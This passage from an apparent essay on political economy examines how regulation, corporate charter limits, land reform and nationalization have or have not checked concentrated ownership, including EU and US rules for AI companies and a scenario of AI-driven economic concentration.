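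The rule also limits the profit on each dollar of capital but not how much the owner invests, so an owner who reinvests for growth would welcome it. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson's *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) showed that a utility gains by buying more equipment than it needs if the allowed return, s, is above its cost of capital. If investors would accept 7 percent and the commission allows 7.5, each extra $1 billion of equipment earns shareholders $5 million a year more than they require. Later tests of this prediction gave mixed results, but Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis's *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (2022) found support for it in American rate cases since the 1980s. It estimates that raising the allowed return on equity by one percentage point increases new investment by about 5 percent.

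To keep a reinvestor's share of total wealth from growing, the commission would have to limit the return to the growth rate of total wealth, which is 4 percent in the slow economy. The limit would also have to cover everything the reinvestor owned. Otherwise the reinvestor could take the utility's dividends and invest them in companies whose returns were not limited.

### How regulated firms influence the rules

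A utility knows its own costs better than the commission does, and it can often choose when to ask for new prices. Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns respond faster to increases in the cost of capital than to decreases. They estimate that customers pay between $2 billion and $20 billion a year more than they would if allowed returns had followed financial markets.

Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, because each firm has far more at stake than any one customer. Sam Peltzman weakened the claim in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), arguing that officials also want votes, so they usually give the industry less than it asks for.

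In an unusually crude case in Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid about $60 million to groups controlled by the speaker of the state House, who pushed through a law that promised more than $1 billion to two nuclear plants. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to a consultant's company shortly before he became chairman of the commission that set FirstEnergy's prices.

Regulatory capture usually doesn't require bribes, and it can end. From 1950 to 1974, the federal board that regulated airlines approved none of the 79 applications to start a new major airline, which protected the existing ones. In 1978, Congress took away the board's control of fares and routes, even though most large airlines objected.

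### Rules for AI developers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models that violate the EU's AI Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires these companies to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Act does not limit how fast a company that meets these requirements can grow.

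Even the maximum fine would hardly affect a large owner. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in revenue and is worth $1 trillion. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would cost it $3 billion, or 0.3 percent of its value. The company would regain that value in about two weeks in the slow economy and in about a day in the fast economy. Paying the maximum fine every year would amount to a 0.3 percent wealth tax.

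The EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms, has a sanction closer to a limit on accumulation. If a company systematically breaks the rules, the Commission can temporarily forbid it to buy certain other companies. Fines under the act have been much milder. Meta's €200 million fine in April 2025 was about half a day's revenue.

US federal commitments are weaker still. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. None of these three commitments concerns how much a company or its owners may hold.

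American states once wrote size limits into corporate charters, but no general rule in the United States or the European Union now limits how much productive capital one owner can accumulate. Some industries have narrower limits. For example, American law generally bars a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. But a bank may grow past 10 percent by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase did, and an exception for failing banks let JPMorgan buy First Republic in 2023.

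### If AI concentrates the economy

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks competition policy could matter more if AI comes to match human abilities. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes an "AI black hole" that could form if advanced systems remain expensive to build and depend on trade secrets. In this scenario, governments eager for growth and worried about foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, which they use to buy up energy, logistics and other industries. The companies then become partners of the security services. Eventually they can punish a rival firm, or even a country, by cutting off its access to AI.

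An antitrust agency could interrupt this process early by blocking the purchases or requiring companies to sell AI to everyone on equal terms. It would have to act before the companies became important to national security, because a government is unlikely to break up companies it relies on for defense. But Carvalho lists two other dangers that do not depend on concentration among AI companies. One is that elites who no longer need workers or soldiers would lose their reasons to support democracy and public welfare.

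Competition can also hurt people who still earn wages. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik 2026), a monopolist charges more for AI than competing firms would, so firms adopt it more slowly and it displaces fewer workers. The wages of workers whom AI can replace fall less than they would under competition, but total output is lower. Jackson and Kanik show that a government could get the higher output by capping the monopolist's price at the competitive level, or by taxing away all its monopoly profit, and could then compensate the workers who lose.

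Their model has no owners who accumulate capital, who are the main difficulty for a majority that wants a cap. Suppose ten competing reinvestors, each with 0.2 percent of all wealth, replace one monopolist with 2 percent. If each earns the monopolist's return, their combined share grows just as fast as the monopolist's would have. Competition can lower their returns, but they still save more than other owners. It may also make them save more, since a company that doesn't reinvest its profits risks falling behind. This is close to Duvenaud's worry about "growth for growth's sake".

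Dividing a fortune among more owners would still help the majority politically, because each owner would have less to lose from a tax. In the ten-owner example based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the owners spent $30 million and defeated the tax 75 percent of the time. If twenty owners shared the same wealth, they would spend $10 million and defeat it half the time. But a breakup divides a fortune only if the shares pass to different people, and in the Standard Oil and AT&T breakups they went to the existing shareholders.

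## Limits written into corporate charters, and how they were lost

In the early nineteenth century, an American business usually needed a special charter from a state legislature to become a corporation. Owners wanted this status because a corporation could hold property in its own name, outlive its founders and often shield its shareholders from its debts. In return, legislators set conditions, some of which limited a company's size even if it treated its rivals fairly.

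### What special charters limited

In 1813 Massachusetts allowed the Boston Manufacturing Company, which built a pioneering cotton mill at Waltham, to raise $400,000. The state had earlier given the owners of Boston's Charles River Bridge the right to collect tolls for 40 years, and then extended the term to 70. Some legislatures also limited landholding, and until 1918 Maryland allowed most mining companies no more than 500 acres. Corporations could not own shares in other corporations unless the law expressly allowed it, so they could not take over an industry by buying their competitors' stock.

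A company could easily stretch the purpose written into its charter. In 1799 the politician Aaron Burr persuaded New York's legislature to charter the Manhattan Company, with $2 million of capital, to supply the city with clean water. One clause let the company use its spare capital in other lawful business, and within months Burr had opened a bank, a predecessor of JPMorgan Chase.

The capital limits also did little to restrain owners who reinvested, because they usually applied to the money shareholders put in, not to profits the company kept. In 1882 the shareholders of Standard Oil of Ohio exchanged stock with a face value of $3.5 million for certificates with a face value of about $70 million. Much of the difference came from profits the company had put back into the business.

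Each charter limit applied to one company, but an investor could own shares in many. By about 1850, some fifteen Boston families, including backers of the Waltham mill, controlled roughly a fifth of the country's cotton spindles and two-fifths of Boston's banking capital through many separately chartered companies. Charters could restrain a corporation that reinvested its profits, but they never capped a person's or a family's fortune.

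### How often states enforced them

If a corporation exceeded its powers, the state could ask a court to revoke its charter. Nobody has a complete count of these cases, but of the more than 20,000 special charters that states granted before the Civil War, few seem to have been revoked because the corporation grew too large. A successful company that reached its limit could ask the legislature to raise it. Legislators had less freedom to tighten a limit after 1819, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that a charter was a contract the state could not change on its own. Many states responded by reserving the right to amend the charters they granted.

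The best-known enforcement came late and concerned the ban on owning other companies. In the 1880s, owners in several industries got around the ban by forming a *trust*, in which the shareholders of competing companies handed their shares to a single board of trustees. The board could then run all the companies together, although none of them owned another. New York's highest court ruled in 1890 that a sugar refiner had forfeited its charter by joining a trust, and in 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust its owners had created. A state's attorney general could therefore still use the old limits against very large businesses, as long as those businesses needed a charter from that state.

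### Why reformers opened incorporation to everyone

Special charters gave legislators a valuable favor to hand out. Business owners with money or political friends could get a charter and sometimes stop their rivals from getting one. The followers of President Andrew Jackson attacked this as a corrupt privilege, and their remedy was general incorporation, under which founders only had to file a certificate.

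Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, searched every state's laws for the first general incorporation acts that covered manufacturers. New York passed one in 1811. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois followed but later repealed theirs, and most states acted only after 1845. By 1860, 27 of 32 states and organized territories had such a law. When states adopted these laws, Democrats controlled about two-thirds of the upper houses and 57 percent of the lower houses.

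The first general incorporation laws kept many of the old limits. New York's 1811 act listed the industries it covered and allowed a company $100,000 of capital, a life of 20 years and no more than nine directors. Ohio's law also reduced the voting power of large shareholders. An investor with 100 shares had about 31 votes, because each share above the tenth counted for less.

Jacksonian Democrats disagreed about how to fight privilege. Hilt contrasts Iowa and Wisconsin, where Democrats controlled both legislatures. Iowa's 1847 law set no maximum capital and let even one person incorporate. In 1849, Wisconsin made shareholders liable for all of a company's debts and gave each of them one vote regardless of how many shares they held. Iowa's Democrats probably hoped that many new companies would make the privilege of incorporating worthless, while Wisconsin's wanted to restrain the companies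 themselves. Wisconsin dropped its harshest rules in 1858. Some "general" laws also excluded people by race. Georgia's applied only to free white citizens, and Maryland's excluded free Black people.

Legislatures usually raised the size limits several times before they abolished them.

| State | Maximum capital for a business corporation | Limit removed |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 in 1811, $2 million until 1881, then $5 million | 1890 |
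| Massachusetts (manufacturers) | $500,000 until 1871, then $1 million | 1899 |
| Pennsylvania | At first $500,000, later $1 million, or $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |
| New Hampshire | $1 million until 1907, then $5 million | 1919 |
| Michigan | At first $100,000, up to $50 million by 1917 | 1921 |

New York's limit rose 50-fold in 70 years, or about 5.7 percent a year, faster than the American economy grew. A dollar limit tightens as the economy grows, so legislators have to keep raising it, and each increase gives companies a chance to lobby for a larger one. In the fast-growing economy described in earlier sections, a fixed limit would shrink by about 60 percent a year relative to total wealth. A limit set as a multiple of average wealth would avoid this problem.

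### How New Jersey sold charters

Before the Civil War, a company generally needed a charter from each state where it operated. Even then, investors could take their money to a neighboring state, which Hilt suggests may be why small states granted charters so freely. By 1840, the states that would still have no general incorporation law in 1860 had granted more than twice as many special charters per person as the other states. Later in the century, states increasingly admitted companies chartered elsewhere, and federal courts stopped states from shutting out interstate trade. A company could then choose one state's charter and do business in every state.

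Beginning in 1888, New Jersey passed laws that let its corporations own shares in other companies, and by 1893 they could buy into almost any business. A revised statute in 1896 set no maximum capital and no fixed lifespan. Owners no longer needed trustees, because a *holding company*, a corporation that owns other corporations, could do the same job legally. The sugar trust reorganized as a New Jersey company with $50 million of capital in 1891, a few months after it lost in New York. In 1899, Standard Oil's owners made their New Jersey company the parent of the rest. John Moody's 1904 survey of American trusts listed seven as the greatest in industry, all with New Jersey charters.

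New Jersey charged 20 cents for each $1,000 of capital when a company incorporated, plus a small yearly tax. U.S. Steel, with $1.1 billion of authorized stock in 1901, would have owed $220,000 at the start and about $59,000 a year. Joel Seligman recounts in *A Brief History of Delaware's General Corporation Law of 1899* (1976) that by 1902 the state had collected enough to abolish its property tax and pay off its debt.

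If U.S. Steel's market power had cost the country $10 million a year in higher prices, New Jersey residents, who were about 2.5 percent of Americans, would have paid about $250,000 of it, several times what the state collected each year. But refusing the charter would not have spared them, because another state would have granted one and kept the fees. Tax competition creates the same problem, except that here the company did not have to move its operations.

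Other states followed. New York removed its capital limit in 1890 and created General Electric by a special act in 1892, reportedly to keep it from incorporating in New Jersey. Delaware copied most of New Jersey's law in 1899 and charged lower fees.

In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey's governor and the president-elect, signed seven laws that restricted mergers, largely banned new holding companies and made directors personally liable for violations. New companies went to Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions in 1917 but never regained its lead. Delaware had already been attracting companies with its lower fees, so Wilson's laws may only have sped up the shift.

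### Brandeis and his critics

In the 1930s Florida charged chain stores a license fee that rose with the number of stores and was higher if the chain operated in more than one county. The Supreme Court struck down the county rule in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state that could once forbid a corporation to grow could also tax it for being large. He supported this with a history of the old limits, which supplies most of the figures in the table above.

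Brandeis thought the industrial states gave up their limits because companies could escape them by incorporating elsewhere and smaller states wanted the fees, not because they had decided the limits were bad. He called the result a race "not of diligence but of laxity". New Jersey's success and its experience after 1913 support his view. Some states kept their limits for another generation, but by then the largest companies had charters from other states.

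The earlier record fits his account less well. Iowa's 1847 law had no capital limit, and Ohio removed its limit in 1852, long before New Jersey attracted the trusts. The historians Lamoreaux and Novak, who edited the 2017 volume *Corporations and American Democracy*, complain that people on all sides of today's arguments about corporations rely on history that is at best outdated.

A second explanation is that the limits got in the way of useful firms. The historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that large companies lasted in industries such as oil refining, where high volume cut costs, and that mergers elsewhere often failed. A steel company could hardly have built a modern works under a $1 million limit. Naomi Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), gives less credit to efficiency. She traces many of the mergers of 1895 to 1904 to price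 wars among manufacturers with heavy fixed costs, who wanted to stop undercutting one another. More than 1,800 firms disappeared into these mergers. Of 93 merged companies whose market share she could establish, 72 controlled at least 40 percent of their industry, though many later lost ground to new competitors. On either account, owners had strong reasons to merge, and New Jersey made merging easy.

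Legal scholars disagree about whether competition among states for corporate charters made the law better or worse. William Cary (1974) thought Delaware favored managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter (1977) replied that investors pay less for shares in a company whose state lets managers cheat them, so managers who need capital will choose a state with law that protects investors. Robert Daines (2001) found that from 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that this advantage had disappeared by the late 1990s.

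This debate is about protecting investors, whereas a human-centered majority wants to know whether voters can stop capital from growing. If Winter is right, the answer is bad for that majority, because states would be competing to write whatever law makes capital most valuable, and no state could win that competition by limiting corporate size.

### Delaware loses some companies

About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and fees from corporations and similar entities bring in more than a quarter of the state's revenue. The yearly franchise tax is capped at $250,000, so it has no effect on how fast a company grows.

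In January 2024 a Delaware judge canceled a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, because the directors who approved it were too close to him. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to reincorporate in Texas. Dropbox later moved to Nevada and Coinbase to Texas. Most large companies stayed, but Delaware's legislature took departures seriously enough to pass a law in March 2025 that makes deals between a company and its controlling shareholder harder to challenge. Most such deals are now protected from lawsuits if either a committee of independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. Full protection previously required both. In December 2025, after Tesla had left, the state's supreme court restored Musk's pay package.

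Texas went further in May 2025. It let companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3 percent of the stock, that shareholders must own before suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3 percent, which would be $30 billion of stock in a company worth $1 trillion.

These laws mostly settle disputes between groups of owners, and none of the states involved is considering a limit on size. But the laws do help founders who control their companies, some of whom resemble reinvestors. They also show how quickly Delaware responds when a few companies leave, even though it has far more companies than New Jersey had in 1913.

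### Montana and Hawaii withdraw a power

Voters in Montana have revived the older idea that a corporation has only the powers its state gives it. Montana banned corporate spending on elections in 1912, after copper-mining magnates had dominated its politics for years. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012 under its 2010 *Citizens United* ruling that corporations have a right to spend independently on elections.

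Without calling it a ban, the campaigners' new plan revokes all the powers a state has given corporations and grants back only those they need for business, which do not include political spending, according to an essay in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025). Montana's supreme court blocked the first version in January 2026 because it made more than one substantive change, which the state does not allow in a constitutional amendment, according to KPAX's *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*. The campaigners rewrote it as an ordinary law, Initiative 194, and about 65 percent of voters approved it in November, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*.

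Initiative 194 takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*, which relays a CNBC report, the law covers nonprofits and labor unions as well as companies, including those registered in other states. Violators can lose limited liability and other privileges until they give up the money they spent and comply. The Republican majority in the legislature can amend or repeal the law, and supporters have promised another vote in 2028 if it does.

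Hawaii's governor had signed a similar law, Act 11, in May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027 unless a court blocks it. A local think tank and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have both sued. According to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing 2026), a page run by a group that supports the law, the judge heard arguments in the first case in October and chose to decide the Chamber's request for an injunction from the written briefs alone. She had not ruled on either request by mid-November. The state's attorney general is leaving office, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged senators to ask the nominee for the post where he stands on the law.

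Opponents say Hawaii has only relabeled a right as a power. *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls the law a sweeping ban on political speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union has told the court that the law conflicts with the First Amendment. *Citizens United* helps the opponents, because the majority wrote that a state cannot make companies give up free speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. Supporters answer that a state takes nothing away if it never grants the power to spend, but the courts may well reject that distinction.

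A limit on corporate size would face a different legal test, because the Constitution gives corporations no comparable right to be large. States chose to give up their capital limits and could restore them for the companies they charter, but those companies would then move their charters to another state.

Even if the two political laws survive, they may do little to help a majority cap fortunes, because both leave individuals free to spend on campaigns. In California, a law like Montana's would have barred the union that sponsored the billionaire tax from funding the campaign for it, but Sergey Brin could still have given his $102 million to defeat it.

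### Limits tied to where a company does business

Montana and Hawaii avoided the weakness that New Jersey exploited. Their laws apply to every company that operates in the state, so a company cannot escape them by getting its charter from Delaware. Florida's tax on chain stores and Texas's early antitrust law worked the same way. In 1900, Texas expelled the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Standard Oil affiliate with a Missouri charter. The company reorganized and returned within months, but Texas sued again, and in 1909 the Supreme Court upheld a second expulsion and a fine of more than $1.6 million.

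Such a law normally applies only to what the company does inside the state. If a state with 5 percent of the national economy limits how many data centers a company can have there, the company can build the next one across the border and grow almost as fast as before. A state could instead refuse entry to any company above a certain worldwide size, but the company would then weigh losing that market against losing future growth. Suppose that in the slow economy, a reinvestor's fortune grows at 7.5 percent. Leaving the state would cut that to 7 percent, while a size limit that held the reinvestor's share of wealth constant would cut it to 4 percent, so the reinvestor would leave.

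A national limit would be harder to escape, and Americans have proposed one several times. President William Howard Taft asked Congress in 1910 to let companies incorporate under federal law, and a bill that Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2018 would have required a federal charter for companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Congress passed neither. A compulsory federal charter would stop large companies from choosing among the states, and Congress could attach size limits to it. Owners could still invest new money in foreign companies, so the limit would hold back their worldwide fortunes only if they valued access to the American market more than the growth they gave up.

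## Land reform and other expropriations of dominant owners

Landlords can't move their land to escape a law the way a company can move its charter to escape a size limit. In countries where most people farmed, land was the main asset, and large landlords lived on rent much as the owners of machines might live on profits after full automation. In the twentieth century, several governments took most of the landlords' land and gave it to the people who worked it. These are the closest precedents for taking an economy's main asset from its owners by law, although most of the governments either did not answer to voters or had the backing of a foreign army.

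### Japan's rice fields

Before Japan's land reform, tenants farmed about 46 percent of the country's farmland and commonly gave the landlord 50 to 60 percent of the crop. The Japanese government drafted a mild reform in November 1945, soon after its defeat. According to *Debating the Allied Occupation of Japan*, General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, rejected the draft and demanded a stronger one. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the final law in October 1946.

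Landlords who lived elsewhere had to sell all their land, and those who lived nearby could keep one hectare rented out. The government bought the rest and sold it to the tenants. Local commissions handled the sales, each with ten elected members: five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land (Chiang, Fan and Hsu 2025, *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine*). The government transferred about 38 percent of all farmland, after which only 10 percent was still rented to tenants.

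Ouchi explains in *The Japanese Land Reform* that the landlords received almost nothing. The government set land prices in the autumn of 1945, when a typical field cost roughly two years' harvest. By 1950 the official price of rice had risen 41-fold, but the land price had not changed, so the same field cost about 5 percent of one year's harvest. Tenants had been offered 24 years to pay but hardly needed that long. Landlords sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the reform.

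Parties on both the left and the right supported the main parts of the law, so a majority of voters may well have wanted it. But the government's own draft had been much weaker, and Chiang and colleagues cite the view that the reform would have been far harder to carry out without the occupation forces.

### Japan's richest families

The occupation also broke up the *zaibatsu*, family-owned groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi that dominated Japanese industry. In October 1946 a government commission took 46 boxes of share and bond certificates from the head offices of those two groups. It went on to seize the shares held by 83 holding companies and the securities of 56 family members. It then sold the shares, offering them first to the companies' employees.

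The families were still paid. Ericson's *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families* found that the commission persuaded the Americans to allow payment in cash instead of bonds that the families could not sell for ten years. Some families apparently bought back shares and regained control of their companies after the occupation ended in 1952.

They lost more to a capital levy that the Diet passed in November 1946. Japan's *Capital Levy Law* (1946) taxed household wealth above 100,000 yen at rates that rose from 25 to 90 percent. A family with 1 million yen owed 54 percent of it. Mitsui Takanaga, who headed one branch of the Mitsui family, reported 47 million yen and owed 87 percent. The ten largest zaibatsu family groups paid 85 percent of their taxable assets.

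Moriguchi and Saez (2010) used tax records to measure the combined effect of the war and the reforms. Adjusted for inflation, the largest estates left at death in Japan (the top 0.01 percent) shrank by a factor of 140 between 1936 and 1949, while moderately large ones shrank by a factor of 18. Much of this decline came from wartime inflation, bombing, and government limits on dividends and rents. By 1945 the war had already cut the richest 1 percent's share of income by about two-thirds, and the later reforms hardly changed that share. But the largest estates kept shrinking for four years after the war.

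Fortunes also stayed smaller for decades. Moriguchi and Saez think taxation was probably one reason, since Japan's top income tax rate stayed between 60 and 75 percent until the late 1980s and its top inheritance tax rate exceeded 70 percent. They also point to strong tenant protections, tax-free accounts for small savers and low corporate dividends. A levy alone cannot keep fortunes small. A reinvestor that lost 85 percent of its fortune to a levy and then paid no further tax would regain its old share of total wealth in about 54 years in the slow economy and 19 years in the fast one.

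### Taiwan and South Korea

The Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing China's civil war, had no obligations to the island's landlords. It ruled under martial law and had killed perhaps 10,000 people when it crushed an uprising in 1947. Few landlords could resist. Before the 1953 land reform, officials surveyed and graded every farm plot on the island, according to Taiwan Today.

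Taiwan protected its landlords from the kind of inflation that had ruined landlords in Japan. Taiwan Review, a government magazine, reports that most of the payment for their land came in bonds redeemable in rice or sweet potatoes, which kept their value when prices rose. The rest came in shares of state companies. Chiang and colleagues note that the government overvalued these shares and that ordinary holders struggled to sell them. A few large landlord families did better, most famously the Koos, who came to control Taiwan Cement.

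In South Korea, the American military government began land reform with land that Japanese owners had left behind, about 30 percent of all tenanted land. In 1949, the new Korean state passed its own law for Korean-owned land. The Korean War delayed the payments and inflation eroded their value, according to K-Developedia. Shin calculates in *Land Reform in Korea, 1950* that the program reached about 70 percent of its goal. Many landlords had sold to their tenants before the program began.

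| Reform | What landlords could keep | What they received | Land transferred | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946–50 | 1 hectare rented out | Fixed 1945 prices, worth about 5% of one harvest by 1950 | 38% of farmland | Government under American occupation |
| Taiwan, 1953 | About 2.9 hectares of average rice land | 2.5 years' harvest, 70% in crop-linked bonds and 30% in shares | Farmers' own share of the land rose from 59% to 90% | Exiled Nationalist government with American funds |
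| South Korea, 1950 | About 3 hectares | 1.5 years' harvest, in bonds that inflation eroded | About 570,000 hectares | New Korean state, after American military rule |

All three governments feared communism. Communists in China and North Korea had won over peasants by promising them land, and American advisers hoped that a reform with some compensation would keep tenants elsewhere from revolting. Landlords might therefore have lost their land even without the reform.

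### Why autocracies took more land than democracies

In *Autocracy and Redistribution*, the political scientist Michael Albertus found that dictatorships took more land from large owners than democracies did. His main data record how much land Latin American governments took from these owners each year from 1930 to 2008. If voters decided such matters, democracies should have taken more, since tenants and laborers far outnumbered landlords. Albertus's dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, reports the same pattern when it adds seizures of banks and natural resources.

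In Albertus's theory, large-scale redistribution happens when rulers have split from the landed elite, and so gain by weakening it, and when few institutions can stop them. Albertus traces such splits to foreign occupation, ethnic differences, new industries whose owners don't depend on land, and rulers who want a state free of the landlords' influence. Democracies usually have more *veto points*, where opponents can block a measure, than autocracies do. Landowners who lose an election may still win in the upper house or the courts, or persuade officials not to apply the law.

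Peru attempted land reform under an elected government and then under a military one within five years. In 1964 the elected president, Fernando Belaúnde, proposed a land reform, but the opposition-controlled Congress exempted the large sugar plantations. General Juan Velasco overthrew him in 1968 and expropriated the sugar plantations the following year. Velasco and his successor redistributed nearly half of the country's farmland. They paid the owners mostly in bonds, which later inflation made almost worthless.

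Land reform in democratic India was much weaker. In the 1950s the states abolished the *zamindars*, who had collected rent and passed part of it to the government as tax. Later laws limited how much land a family could own, but landowners were powerful in the state legislatures that wrote them. The laws had generous exemptions, and owners had time to divide their land on paper among relatives. Under these limits, the states redistributed less than 2 percent of India's farmland. West Bengal and Kerala, where voters elected communist governments, did considerably more for tenants.

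Albertus's statistical tests support both parts of the theory, but they cannot fully establish what causes what. A ruler may break with landowners because he has already decided to take their land. Deciding whether a ruler had split from the elite also requires historical judgment, and a split is easier to see after the estates are gone. Many dictators were allied with landlords and protected them, so the theory doesn't imply that autocracy itself helps the poor.

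Chile is an important exception to democracies' poor record on land reform. Its elected governments took about two-fifths of the farmland between 1965 and 1973, when a military coup ended the program. The military government returned some of the land to its former owners. In Guatemala, an American-backed coup overthrew an elected president in 1954, two years after he began a land reform. Democracies' record may be poor partly because coups overthrew some of the governments that tried.

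According to *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022), democracies typically redistribute by taxing and transferring yearly income. They leave the distribution of wealth mostly intact because opponents can block changes to wealth more easily. These transfers counter the charge that democracies neglect the poor, but they do not help a majority that wants to cap wealth.

Democratic majorities can also take assets and pay for them in full. In 1967, when 72 private owners held 47 percent of Hawaii's land, the legislature let tenants ask the state to buy the lots under their homes and resell the lots to them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984). The Constitution still required fair payment, so the owners received the value of their land in cash. An owner who reinvests for growth would use that cash to buy more machines.

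### What happened to the farms and to political power

Farm output held up in East Asia because the reforms changed who owned a field but usually not who farmed it. Becoming owners also gave tenants more reason to work. In the model by Kim and Lee (2025), a Korean tenant gives the landlord half of any extra rice he grows, while an owner keeps it all. *Tenancy, Land Redistribution, and Economic Growth* found that South Korea's reform raised farm productivity, and that secondary school enrollment rose most where more farmers became owners. Decades later the small plots became a handicap in both Japan and South Korea, because they kept efficient farmers from expanding.

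Zimbabwe's government replaced the farmers along with the owners. In February 2000 voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take white-owned farms without paying for the land. Within weeks, supporters of President Robert Mugabe began to occupy farms, and his party changed the constitution through parliament instead. The government took most of the roughly 4,500 large white-owned farms. The tobacco crop fell from 237 million kilograms in 2000 to about 49 million in 2008, and the economy shrank by more than 40 percent, though reckless money printing was also to blame. Tobacco production later recovered, mostly on small farms that borrowed money and supplies from buyers.

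Land reform often strengthened the government that carried it out. Mexico's president Lázaro Cárdenas distributed about 18 million hectares between 1934 and 1940, mostly to villages called *ejidos*. Until 1992 their members could not legally sell or mortgage the land, and they depended on officials for credit. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (Albertus et al., 2016) found that Mexico's ruling party, which stayed in power until 2000, gave out more land in election years and where it feared unrest.

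A ruler can also use seized land to reward allies. In a model by Davies and colleagues, an autocrat gives some land to elites to secure their support and some to farmers to reduce their opposition, which can leave land ownership more unequal than before. Zimbabwe partly followed this pattern, since officials and their associates received many of the larger farms.

Chiang and colleagues studied how new landowners in Japan and Taiwan later voted. In 1955, Japanese localities where more households had received land voted more for conservative parties and less for the Socialists, even though a Socialist had been prime minister during part of the reform. In Taiwan, places with more redistribution later voted more for the Kuomintang, and their residents were more hostile to opposition parties. Chiang and colleagues conclude that people who acquire property want stability. A majority that wins a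 share of the capital might therefore become less willing to confront the remaining large owners.

### Oil fields with foreign owners

Governments that wanted to take oil fields usually had no powerful domestic owners to fight. Iraq nationalized its main foreign producer in 1972, Venezuela took over foreign companies in 1976, and Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from four American companies in stages that ended in 1980. Mahdavi (2014) counts 45 oil nationalizations since the 1930s. A blog post, *Resource nationalism* (2008), quotes other researchers who count 73 between 1960 and 2002, evidently under a broader definition. In both counts, most took place in the 1970s. Mahdavi reports that state companies controlled 73 to 95 percent of the world's oil reserves by 2012.

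When governments nationalized oil, foreign companies had already paid for wells and pipelines they could not take with them. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In their VoxEU summary, they add that this also holds within a single country over time, so the result does not come only from comparing stable democracies with dictatorships.

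Elected governments have also nationalized oil. Venezuela was a democracy when it took over its oil industry in 1976, and it paid the companies about $1 billion. But foreign intervention can also protect owners. After Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the country's oil in 1951, a British boycott cut off its exports, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh.

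Guriev and colleagues regard nationalization as inefficient, because private companies usually run oil fields better and governments could tax them instead. Saudi Arabia reduced the inefficiency by keeping the American companies as contractors and customers. The gains from nationalization went to whoever controlled the government, which in most oil states was not an elected majority.

### Sweden's plan to shift ownership gradually

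Sweden is the best test of whether voters in a rich democracy can transfer ownership of companies. In 1975 a group led by the economist Rudolf Meidner proposed *wage-earner funds* to LO, the main federation of Swedish unions. Each year, large companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits and give them to union-controlled funds. According to New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?*, the funds would have owned a majority of Swedish capital after 20 to 35 years.

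If a company earns a yearly profit of π on its value, the funds' stake after t years is

1 − e^(−0.2πt).

The funds' stake would reach half after about 35 years at a 10 percent profit rate, about 20 years at 17 percent, and three and a half years at the fast economy's 100 percent return. For the other shareholders, the plan works like a wealth tax set at 20 percent of the profit rate. This tax would be 1.5 percent in the slow economy, less than half of what a cap requires, and 20 percent in the fast one, twice what a cap requires. The funds would keep the shares, so the plan would not reduce the amount of capital.

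LO's congress overwhelmingly endorsed the plan in June 1976. The plan and nuclear energy were both major issues in the election three months later, when the Social Democrats lost power for the first time in four decades. They returned to office in 1982 and passed a much weaker law the next year. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* describes five regional funds, financed by taxes on profits and wages, that could hold no more than 17.5 billion kronor in total. No fund could own more than 8 percent of a company. Tens of thousands of business owners and their supporters marched against the law in Stockholm, but the Social Democrats still won the 1985 election.

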